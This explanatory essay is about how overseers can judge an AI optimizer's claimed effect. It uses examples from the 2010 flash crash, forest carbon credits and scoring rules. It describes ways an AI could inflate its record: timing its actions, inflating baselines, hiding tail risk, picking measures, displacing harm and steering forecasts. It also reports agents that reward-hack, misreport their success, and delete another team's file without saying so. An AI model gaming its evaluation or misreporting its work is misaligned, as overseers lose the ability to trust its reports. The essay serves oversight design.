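The square-root figure comes from putting Kyle and Obizhaeva's volume and volatility into the formula. The 9 percent reflects their observation that this order took 20 minutes, while two earlier orders of similar size took five or six hours, making this one about 15 times as fast. Depending on the model, then, the order explains almost none of the crash or more than all of it. Their theory predicted a fall of 10.8 percent when Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions in 2008, close to the 9.4 percent that European shares fell. But they brought in speed to explain the flash crash after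 the theory's ordinary estimate had come out eight times too low.

They also calculate that sales this large should occur several times a year, and hardly any of them are followed by a crash. The order was therefore far from sufficient to cause the crash, though it may well have been necessary.

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified every account trading the E-mini. They classified the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, then checked whether that behaviour changed. As prices fell, the relationship between prices and trading stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers. Together, the two groups never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

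This is good evidence that high-frequency traders did not suddenly change how they traded, but weaker evidence that they did no harm. A way of trading that does no damage in a calm market could still deepen a crash, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without them. The study also does not independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of the same research. Menkveld and Yueshen explain the crash differently in INSEAD Knowledge. They write that just before the crash, prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues, and the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. A large seller in one venue could then rely only on the buyers there.

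### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing. It alleged that Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them to keep them at least three price levels away from the best offer. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to accept them. On 6 May the program ran for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million in orders. The CFTC claimed only that the spoofing contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

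Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May, the day of the crash. His guilt did not depend on whether he had caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that the judge imposed a year of home detention after prosecutors praised Sarao's help in identifying other cheats.

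Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao was a but-for cause. They examined every change to the visible E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but far from the current price. On a variety of sample days, order imbalances that far from the price had almost no relationship with later price movements. They also argue that even if the spoofing set off the crash, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

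Their statistical test has a gap, which they partly concede. An average over sample days may not apply to a market on the edge of collapse, and they cannot rule out that some programs monitored distant orders and withdrew because of them. They also found that reports of some trades began to arrive late as the crash started, and that the recovery began soon after the system started labelling them as delayed. They could not tell whether the delays caused the crash or resulted from it.

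### Why several acts can each look decisive

Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of actions that day might have triggered the crash. An invented example shows how a single action can make the difference even without chaos. Buyers can absorb 100 units of selling before they withdraw. Nervous investors sell 70, a large algorithm sells 25, and fake orders induce others to sell 10. The total is 105, and the market crashes. It would not have crashed without the algorithm (80 units) or without the fake orders (95 units), so both were but-for causes, and each party can truthfully say that the crash would not have happened without the other.

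The verdict is sensitive to how much the nervous investors sold. If they had sold 80, the crash would still have happened without the fake orders, so only the algorithm would have been a but-for cause. If they had sold 95, neither the algorithm nor the fake orders would have been a but-for cause.

Nobody knows the market's true limit, so an investigator has to work with probabilities. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 160, and the nervous investors sell 70 as before. The probability of a crash is 45 percent with both acts, 35 percent without the fake orders and 20 percent without the algorithm. Extra selling never prevents a crash in this example, so the probability of necessity is 1 − p0/p1, where p1 is the probability of a crash with both acts and p0 is the probability without the act in question. This is 22 percent for the fake orders and 56 percent for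 the algorithm. These figures at least distinguish the two acts, though in 2010 nobody could have said with much confidence what range to use for the limit.

### Central banks that buy a falling currency

A central bank that defends its currency tends to buy when the price is already falling, much as an optimizer nudges the most dangerous storms. Suppose a currency drops 2 percent by noon, and the bank's buying then raises it by half a percentage point, so it ends the day down 1.5 percent. On days without intervention, the currency does not move on average. Comparing the two kinds of day would wrongly suggest that buying lowers the currency by 1.5 percent.

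Judging the bank by what happens next can instead make its purchase look more effective than it was. If daily changes are independent and normally distributed, a fall of two standard deviations will be followed by a smaller fall or a rise 98 percent of the time. A bank that buys after such a fall and counts a slower fall as a success will therefore nearly always appear to succeed, even if the purchase did nothing.

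Researchers can shorten the event window to the minutes around the purchase, which helps unless traders expected it. They can also look for days when the currency had fallen just as far and the bank didn't buy, though it may have had a reason not to. Kearns and Rigobon (2005), in *Identifying the Efficacy of Central Bank Interventions*, used the Australian central bank's decision to stop making small interventions, which changed when it acted but, they assumed, not how the currency responded. They estimated that buying US$100 million worth of Australian dollars raised the currency by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, mostly on the same day. Researchers using simpler methods had often found that such purchases lowered it.

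An overseer could create changes like this on purpose by choosing dates at random and, on those dates, raising or lowering the threshold at which an optimizer may trade.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Several optimizers can also together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading programs learned by reinforcement. The programs earned more than competitive profits, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate. In some conditions, they learned to trade cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and to punish departures. In others, they merely shared a bias. After bad luck in a noisy market, they learned to avoid aggressive trading and never tried it often enough to discover that it was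 profitable.

In a simulation, researchers can calculate what competitive traders would have earned. A real market has no such baseline, and randomising one firm's orders between two programs would not supply it, because the firm's rivals would be holding back in both cases. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted it, so either station could claim that the other's adoption was decisive. This evidence from outside finance suggests that a trial would have to switch the software on and off for whole markets at a time.

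In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that they might collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or noticing it. Laws that depend on intent are hard to apply to such conduct. Sarao admitted to placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, but if a model learns spoofing by trial and error, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it.

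## How a system could make its record look better than it is

A trading program can learn spoofing by trial and error without anyone intending it, and an optimizer can likewise learn to inflate its record. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an optimizer and keeps whichever shows the larger fall in flood damage. Version A reduces damage by 5 percent. Version B has no effect but tends to act just before dry spells, so damage is 15 percent lower after its actions than before them, and the developer keeps it. Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times, strengthening whatever raises the measured result. A flaw in the measure is enough to inflate the record, just as errors in a weather model are enough to make the best of 100 useless nudges look effective.

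### Acting when conditions are about to improve

A very high reading is usually due partly to luck, so the next reading tends to be closer to normal. If a reading is z standard deviations above normal and successive readings have a correlation of r, the next one will on average be r × z standard deviations above normal. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose an optimizer orders restrictions whenever weekly hospital admissions for a common infection are two standard deviations above normal, and r is 0.5. The next week's admissions will on average be only one standard deviation above normal, even if the restrictions do nothing. If admissions follow a normal distribution, they will fall 88 percent of the time, so a before-and-after comparison will flatter the operator as it flatters a central bank that buys after a sharp fall. (This does not apply while a new epidemic is growing,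 when each week's count tends to exceed the last.)

People make this mistake in good faith. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described flight instructors who were sure that praise made trainee pilots worse and shouting made them better. They praised unusually good manoeuvres and shouted after unusually bad ones, and the next attempt tended to be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructors said.

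Forest conservation is a slower example. Developers of REDD+ projects (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) estimate how much forest people would have cleared without the project. They sell a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they say the project kept out of the air, and companies buy the credits to offset their own emissions. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, point out that projects in the Brazilian Amazon based these estimates on the high deforestation rates before 2004. Government policies then cut forest loss sharply until 2012, so the projects probably received credit for forest that the policies had saved.

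The developers may not have foreseen this fall in deforestation, but anyone who does foresee one can profit from it. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* that over-crediting could continue under newer rules if regions tend to join when their deforestation is about to drop.

If the improvements after a system acts would have happened anyway, conditions will improve just as much on holdouts, the occasions when it could not act. Another sign is an improvement that begins before the action could have worked. If there are no holdouts, an investigator can look up equally extreme readings from before the system began operating and see how far they fell without intervention. But a system with a better forecast than the investigator's could pick the high readings that are about to drop, and the old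 records would not reveal this. Only holdouts drawn after the system has proposed an action reliably avoid this problem.

### Inflating the baseline

A system's claimed benefit is the baseline minus the actual result, so a modest error in the baseline can become a large error in the claim. Suppose a region would have had 100 floods without the system and had 80 with it. The system prevented 20 floods, but a baseline of 120 would double the claimed benefit to 40.

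West and colleagues looked for this error in 27 REDD+ projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. The developers had set their baselines in advance, often by assuming past deforestation would continue. For each site, the researchers built a synthetic control from unprotected areas elsewhere in the country that had faced similar pressure before the project began. They discarded five of the 31 sites because the match was poor. Only six of the remaining 26 showed some evidence of losing less forest than their controls (eight in the version later published in *Science*).

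For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' baselines implied up to 89 million carbon credits by 2020. Comparison with the controls supported 5.5 million, or about 6 percent. By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions.

West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the baselines were too high. Developers may have forecast wrongly, they had little reason to correct baselines that the rules fixed for ten years, and some may have deliberately inflated them to sell more credits.

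Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, rejected the findings. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), it objected that the study covered only about a quarter of its registered projects, compared some of them with places hundreds of kilometres away, and ignored local causes of deforestation. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues reported that one Congolese project in dense rainforest had four control areas, three of them mostly savanna. Leaving out one step in the selection of controls reversed the results for seven sites. They also found two calculation errors, and correcting these raised the share of supported credits to 9.8 percent.

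Their broadest objection was to the satellite data. If a dataset detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share f of intact forest as cleared, it shrinks the difference between two areas of equal size:

measured difference = true difference × (d − f).

Mitchard and colleagues put d at 0.19 and f at 0.08 for the drier parts of Africa, so only 11 percent of a project's benefit would show up there. For wet tropical forest, the figures are 0.83 and 0.002. Correcting for the wet-forest figures would raise 9.8 percent only to about 12 percent.

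Mitchard works for Space Intelligence, a mapping company, and another of the paper's authors belonged to a Verra advisory group. Verra has since chosen Space Intelligence to help make its new baseline maps, according to decarbonfuse's *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps* (2026). The objections should still be judged on their merits, and later studies have tested two of them.

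Swinfield and colleagues, who combined six evaluations of 44 projects, tested the objection that public satellite data miss deforestation that the developers' own maps detect. Inside the projects, a European Union dataset showed more deforestation than the developers' maps did. This weakens the objection, although West and colleagues used a different dataset.

*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection about local causes by calculating how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to close the gap between claims and estimates for 23 projects. Five projects had claimed less than the researchers estimated, so they had no excess to explain. An unmeasured cause as strong as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest measured factor, would account for the excess in five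 of the others. One three times as strong would still leave the excess in six projects unexplained.

A fourth study, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found larger benefits than earlier studies had, but far smaller ones than developers had claimed. iDiv, a German research centre that took part, reported that most Colombian projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the study's estimate.

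| Study | Projects | Share of the claimed benefit supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 6% |
| The same, with corrections by Mitchard and colleagues | 18 | 10% |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |

These estimates are not independent, because Swinfield and colleagues drew on work by the other teams. By Swinfield and colleagues' count, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, so the estimates do not mean that the projects failed. Without the nine largest sellers of credits, the overall exaggeration falls from 10.7 times to about four times.

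Much of the exaggeration came from choices that the rules left to developers. They picked reference areas that were easier to reach and less forested than the project areas, so people were more likely to clear them. Developers could also choose among several approved methods, and some of the methods they didn't use would have given much more credible baselines.

Verra has since taken much of this choice away. Verra's *REDD has never been easy* explains that under a method called VM0048, developers no longer draw their own reference region or collect their own baseline data. Outside firms forecast deforestation for a whole jurisdiction, and each project receives a share of one fixed total, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years*. Verra also shortened the period between baseline reviews from ten years to six. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection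 of tropical forests* reports that the new rules were not yet fully in use in April 2026.

Swinfield and colleagues welcome these changes but want developers to receive credits only after the protected forest has been compared with similar unprotected forest. A forecast can be badly wrong even if the forecaster has no stake in it. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by up to 100 percent.

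An overseer can check an optimizer's baseline by applying it to holdouts, the cases where the optimizer does not intervene. If the baseline predicts 30 floods over 100 holdouts and only 20 occur, it is probably too high. The overseer should then correct it and have someone who gains nothing from the result produce the next one. This matters even more when the baseline uses forecasts that the optimizer reports.

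### Trading small gains for a rare disaster

An optimizer can improve its record for years by accepting a small risk of an enormous loss. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young analysed this problem in fund management in 2010. A manager with no skill can put a fund in safe assets and sell other investors insurance against an unlikely event. In most years the event does not happen, the fund keeps the premium, and the manager appears to have beaten the market.

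Suppose the fund earns 5 percent more than safe assets each year unless the event happens, in which case it loses everything. If the insurance is fairly priced, the event has a yearly probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 percent. The chance of ten years without the event is 1/1.05^10, or 61 percent. The fund's record would then look exactly like that of a manager who earns the extra 5 percent through skill. Foster and Young showed that it is very hard to design a performance fee that rewards skilled managers without also rewarding such imitators. Delaying bonuses, or taking them back after a loss, does not remove the problem.

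A public-health optimizer could produce a similar record without selling anything. In an invented example, it suppresses small outbreaks every winter, which saves 10 million a year. Fewer people become immune, so the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic rises from 1 to 3 percent. If such an epidemic would cost 1,000 million, the extra risk costs an average of 20 million a year, twice the savings.

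| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 3% | 74% |

A decade without a catastrophe was likely at either level of risk, so the operator's record of 100 million in savings and no catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is the lower one. An overseer who at first thought the two risks equally plausible should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50 to 55 percent. Ruling out a 3 percent annual risk at the usual 5 percent significance level would take 99 years without a catastrophe. If 100 cities ran systems with that risk, about 74 would get through a decade without one and could show that record to the others.

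Forest projects can also suffer losses late. Rimba Raya in Indonesia, the fifth-largest offset project in the world, dates from 2011. *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026) cites a CarbonPlan report that fires starting in August 2026 burned more than a quarter of the project's area. The fires do not show that the project had raised the risk, but the years before them gave buyers little idea of how much carbon they could lose.

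When a system shows a long run of steady small gains, an overseer should ask what could make it lose heavily. The overseer can often measure this exposure before any disaster, for instance as the share of people without immunity or the amount a fund would lose if prices fell by a fifth. If the exposure grows while the record improves, the system may be improving its record by taking more risk. The overseer can estimate the added risk by simulating extreme conditions and subtract the expected loss from each year's result. In the example, this turns a yearly gain of 10 million into a loss of 10 million. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out treats the expected loss as zero.

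### Choosing what to measure

An operator who picks the threshold, area and period after the event can usually find a measure that shows success. Five thresholds, four areas and three periods make 60 possible measures. If the optimizer has no effect and the measures are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one passes a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Real measures overlap, which lowers the chance, but someone who sees only the chosen measure cannot tell how many others the operator tried.

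A fixed measure can also distort what the optimizer does. If it scores points for keeping a river below five metres, it gets full credit for lowering a flood from 5.1 to 4.9 metres and none for lowering one from seven metres to six, so it will learn to neglect the worst floods. Similarly, after the government told hospitals in England to deal with emergency patients within four hours, a striking number of patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline. Results clustered just inside a threshold are the warning sign, and the remedy is to score total damage.

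A system can also improve its record by moving harm outside the area being measured. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, regulators limited pollution at ground level. Many power companies complied by building taller chimneys, which made the air nearby cleaner but sent sulphur dioxide into other states, until Congress restricted the practice in 1977. An optimizer scored only on a city's rainfall could learn to shift the rain to the next district.

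Written rules about the area may not be enough. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* describes how projects managed to "gerrymander" their reference areas despite rules on how to select them. Someone other than the operator should draw the boundary before the trial starts, and the analysis should be repeated for a much larger area and a longer period. A benefit that shrinks as the area grows suggests that the system is moving harm outside the original boundary.

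### Contaminating the comparison

A system can also spoil a comparison by changing the comparison group, as when infections spread from one region to the next. Suppose two forests would each lose 100 hectares, but a project drives loggers from one into the other, and they lose 70 and 130 instead. The project appears to have saved 60 hectares but has saved none. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues think REDD+ projects are more likely to increase clearing elsewhere than to reduce it, so even the independent estimates may be too high. West and colleagues say that somebody could also degrade the control areas on purpose.

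Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that Russian chemical plants had sharply increased their output of industrial waste gases once they could earn credits by destroying them. Much of the gas they destroyed would not have existed without the scheme. Swinfield and colleagues see a related risk in forests, where people who expect a region to join a crediting scheme might clear more land beforehand, which would raise the region's baseline.

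Routine retraining can contaminate a baseline that comes from an AI forecasting model. These models learn from past weather, and after some years the records from a steered region include the effects of steering. Suppose an optimizer raises a city's flood risk from 20 to 30 percent per storm. A baseline model trained on older storms predicts 20 percent, so comparing its prediction with the actual flood rate reveals the harm. After engineers retrain the model on steered storms, it predicts 30 percent and the comparison no longer shows the harm. Retraining would hide a benefit in the same way, so an operator has a reason to update the baseline only when that makes the optimizer's record look better.

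An investigator can detect this by running the old and new baseline models on the same storms. If each retraining moves the baseline closer to the optimizer's results, the data are probably contaminated. Keeping a frozen copy of the original model helps for a while, but the copy becomes less accurate as the climate changes. It is better to update the baseline only with data from holdouts and from regions the optimizer has not affected. Investigators can check for displaced harm by using more distant comparison areas, as they do for epidemics.

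### How often AI agents exploit their scoring

AI agents already exploit flaws in how people score them, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

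In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Like the power companies with their tall chimneys, it met its target in a way that harmed people the target didn't take into account.

Cheating can inflate a record considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. On average, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. Increasingly explicit warnings not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. The rates seem lower in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found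 that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them.

All these rates depend on what the tester counts and detects. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute rates for any model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its results as lower bounds.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The warning is reasonable, but the percentages from these tests do not carry over to weather or epidemics. An agent working on a computer can often find the answer key or alter the program that scores it, and it learns at once whether a trick worked. An optimizer that acts on hurricanes cannot change what a storm does by editing a file, and with ten storms a year it has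 few chances to learn from real outcomes which tricks work. In a simulator, however, it can practise on millions of storms and exploit any fault in the model. Trading programs are closer to the agents in these tests, because their actions and results are digital and feedback comes quickly.

A low cheating rate also doesn't show that a system's record is accurate. UK AISI counts behaviour as cheating if a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An optimizer that makes its record misleading by acting at convenient moments, or by letting a rare risk grow to save money, may do neither, so it could pass such a test perfectly.

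A more relevant test would use a simulated world, as in the control simulation experiments on storms, so that the tester knows the optimizer's true effect. The tester would deliberately train the optimizer on a flawed measure, such as a before-and-after comparison or a count of floods only within the city limits. If the measured benefit keeps rising during training while the true benefit does not, the optimizer is learning to exploit the flaw.

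## Paying for honest forecasts from the system being judged

An optimizer that can pick out the storms about to weaken has a better forecast than the people checking its record. That forecast would make a good baseline if the evaluator could trust it, but an operator who earns money by beating the baseline has a reason to overstate it. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay forecasters so that honest reports earn the most, and when such schemes fail. An operator is paid in money, and the equivalent for the AI system is the score that developers use to train it or to choose between versions.

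### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to gain by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they always expect to lose by it. A common example is the Brier score,

−(f − y)²,

where f is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

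Suppose an optimizer's best estimate of the chance of a flood is 30 percent. If it reports 30 percent, its expected score is −(0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), or −0.21. Reporting either 10 or 50 percent lowers this to −0.25. A rule that set the penalty equal to the distance between f and y would not be proper, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest report and only 0.30 for a report of zero.

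When the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

−(f − p)² − p(1 − p).

The first part is the penalty for misreporting. The second part reflects the uncertainty of the event itself and is largest when the event has an even chance of happening. This second part does no harm if the forecaster cannot influence which event is scored or how likely that event is, but an optimizer can often influence both.

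### Forecasts about the action not taken

To judge an intervention such as cloud seeding, the evaluator wants two forecasts of the flood risk, one with seeding and one without. Once an aircraft has seeded the clouds, the evaluator can score only the first forecast, because no one can observe what would have happened without seeding. The operator could therefore put the risk without seeding at 90 percent and face no penalty for exaggerating.

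A forecaster can also influence the decision through the forecast for the action not taken, which is never scored. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster who reports 20 percent for the better action and 25 percent for the worse one gets the worse one chosen, and expects a better score of −0.19 because its result is easier to predict. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success, but the forecast for the chosen action is accurate, and it is the only one that anyone can check.

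The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the decision-maker takes the one that looks best. Robin Hanson, who proposed them in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit this. For example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, but the last trader believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports that belief, the company chooses wind, the bets on solar are cancelled, and the trader earns nothing because the market was already right about wind. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the trader can expect a reward for correcting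 the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting the best strategy only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an action that has no chance, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. If every action has some chance, the decision-maker can divide each score by the probability of the action taken, as in the inverse-probability weighting of randomised trials. On average, a trader then earns as much as if the decision-maker had tried every action. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will study everything if any question might be marked and the less likely ones carry more weight.

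An overseer who already keeps some storms as holdouts can also use them to score the forecasts, but the scores will be noisy. In an invented example, an optimizer correctly puts the flood risk without a nudge at 30 percent for every storm. If 5 percent of storms are holdouts, the rest contribute nothing to this score. Each holdout's score is multiplied by 20 to compensate, so it contributes −1.8 if the city stays dry or −9.8 if it floods. The average per storm is −0.21, the same as if every storm were a holdout, but the standard deviation is 1.23 instead of 0.18. Averaging the scores to the same precision would take 45 times as many storms.

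The table's last column shows how many storms must pass before the expected penalty for reporting 40 percent instead of 30 equals the penalty's standard deviation.

| Share of holdouts | Weight of each holdout's score | Standard deviation per storm | Storms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.33 | 170 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.59 | 420 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.23 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.78 | 8,500 |

At ten storms a year, 1,700 storms would take 170 years, so an operator with a ten-year contract could reasonably ignore the incentive to be honest, even though it exists on average. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities expose whoever pays the forecasters to large worst-case losses. The incentive also disappears if the operator doubts that the overseer would really leave a dangerous hurricane alone.

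In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random decisions by paying the expert in shares of the project. The decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation, and each share pays in proportion to how well things turn out, so the expert gains most by recommending the best action. If the price rises with each share bought, the expert also reveals what the action is worth. For example, if the first share costs $1, the second $2 and so on, an expert who buys 60 shares must expect each to pay about $60.

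They prove that, in general, such a scheme can reward honest reports only of the outcome's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about other features would favour actions with predictable outcomes, including one that is certain to end badly. The scheme also cannot let any expert profit when the project fails, so experts cannot bet against it.

Shares would give the operator a good reason to reduce flood damage, but they would not reveal the baseline, because they would pay just as well after a naturally calm season. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another way to avoid random decisions, in which two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the decision towards an easily predicted action, because its rivals' scores improve as well. But this guarantees honesty only about the action taken. An evaluator who wants to reward an honest forecast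 of what would happen without the nudge still needs to leave some storms un-nudged.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on public forecasts, which can make the forecasts come true or prove them wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. Suppose announcing a 0 percent chance of a bank run produces a chance above zero, and announcing 100 percent produces one below 100. Somewhere in between, the announced chance and the resulting chance must be equal.

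Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain that a model can predict well in such a setting either by learning how the world behaves or by steering the world towards a state that is easier to predict.

A proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for steering the outcome. In an invented example, the chance of a bank run is 22.5 percent plus a quarter of whatever chance the forecaster announces. A forecast of 30 percent is exactly right and has an expected Brier score of −0.21. A forecast of 20 percent is wrong, because announcing it makes the chance 27.5 percent, but its expected score is higher, at −0.205. The error lowers the score by about 0.006, but the calmer depositors make the outcome more predictable, which raises it by about 0.011.

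Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every strictly proper rule can favor an inaccurate forecast, and that under fairly mild assumptions the forecast with the best expected score almost never turns out to be right. For events with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that make the error as small as one likes, but only by rewarding accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

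Even an honest forecaster may have a choice between forecasts that would each prove accurate once announced. In one example of a bank run, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all do so. The Brier score rates 10 and 90 percent equally, at −0.09, even though the bank is fairly safe after the first forecast and close to ruin after the second.

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50 percent, and distancing always prevents one. If a large outbreak is certain without distancing, no single forecast can be right. But the forecasts "a large outbreak without distancing" and "a small outbreak with distancing" are both right whatever the officials do. An evaluator also needs both forecasts to judge the intervention.

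The remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the officials' decision and in no other way. It fails if people read the forecast and stay at home without being told to. The operator could prevent this by showing the forecast only to the overseer until the outcome is known.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. If an event happens on a share q of n comparable occasions with the same action, the penalty for a forecast f is

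(f − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error of the forecast, so the system gains nothing by making the event more predictable. It needs at least two comparable occasions for each action, and in practice many more, so it suits border testing or routine trading much better than hurricanes.

Developers can also choose a training method that doesn't reward the system for steering outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that adjust the forecast to fit the outcomes while treating the outcomes as fixed. If the process converges, it reaches a forecast that comes true, though the starting point may determine which one.

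### Passing tests without knowledge

Instead of paying for accuracy, an overseer could use the system's forecasts only if the system passes a test. The usual test is calibration, which requires that an event happen on about 30 percent of the days when the forecaster gave it a 30 percent chance. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

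One version of the trick uses only round figures (0, 10, 20 percent and so on) and records how often it rains after each forecast. A forecast of 0 percent can never have been too high and one of 100 percent can never have been too low, so unless some figure already has an accurate record, there must be two neighbouring figures, say 30 and 40 percent, where the lower has so far been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If it rains, the record improves if the forecaster picked 40 percent and worsens if they picked 30 percent. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds of picking each figure, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains. Over time the average error shrinks to about the gap between the figures.

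Other tests share calibration's weakness. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a broader result that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2003. If a test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and an expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass it, then a completely ignorant forecaster can also be likely to pass it, whatever happens. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, extended this result in 2008.

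The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and would probably pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that moving second gives no advantage when players may randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that does about as well without the announcement.

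Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). The test has to use more than the forecasts actually issued, because a forecaster can manipulate any test that uses only those. Human experts can hardly write down what they would have predicted after every possible history, but an evaluator can run a frozen copy of an AI model on as many invented histories as the test requires.

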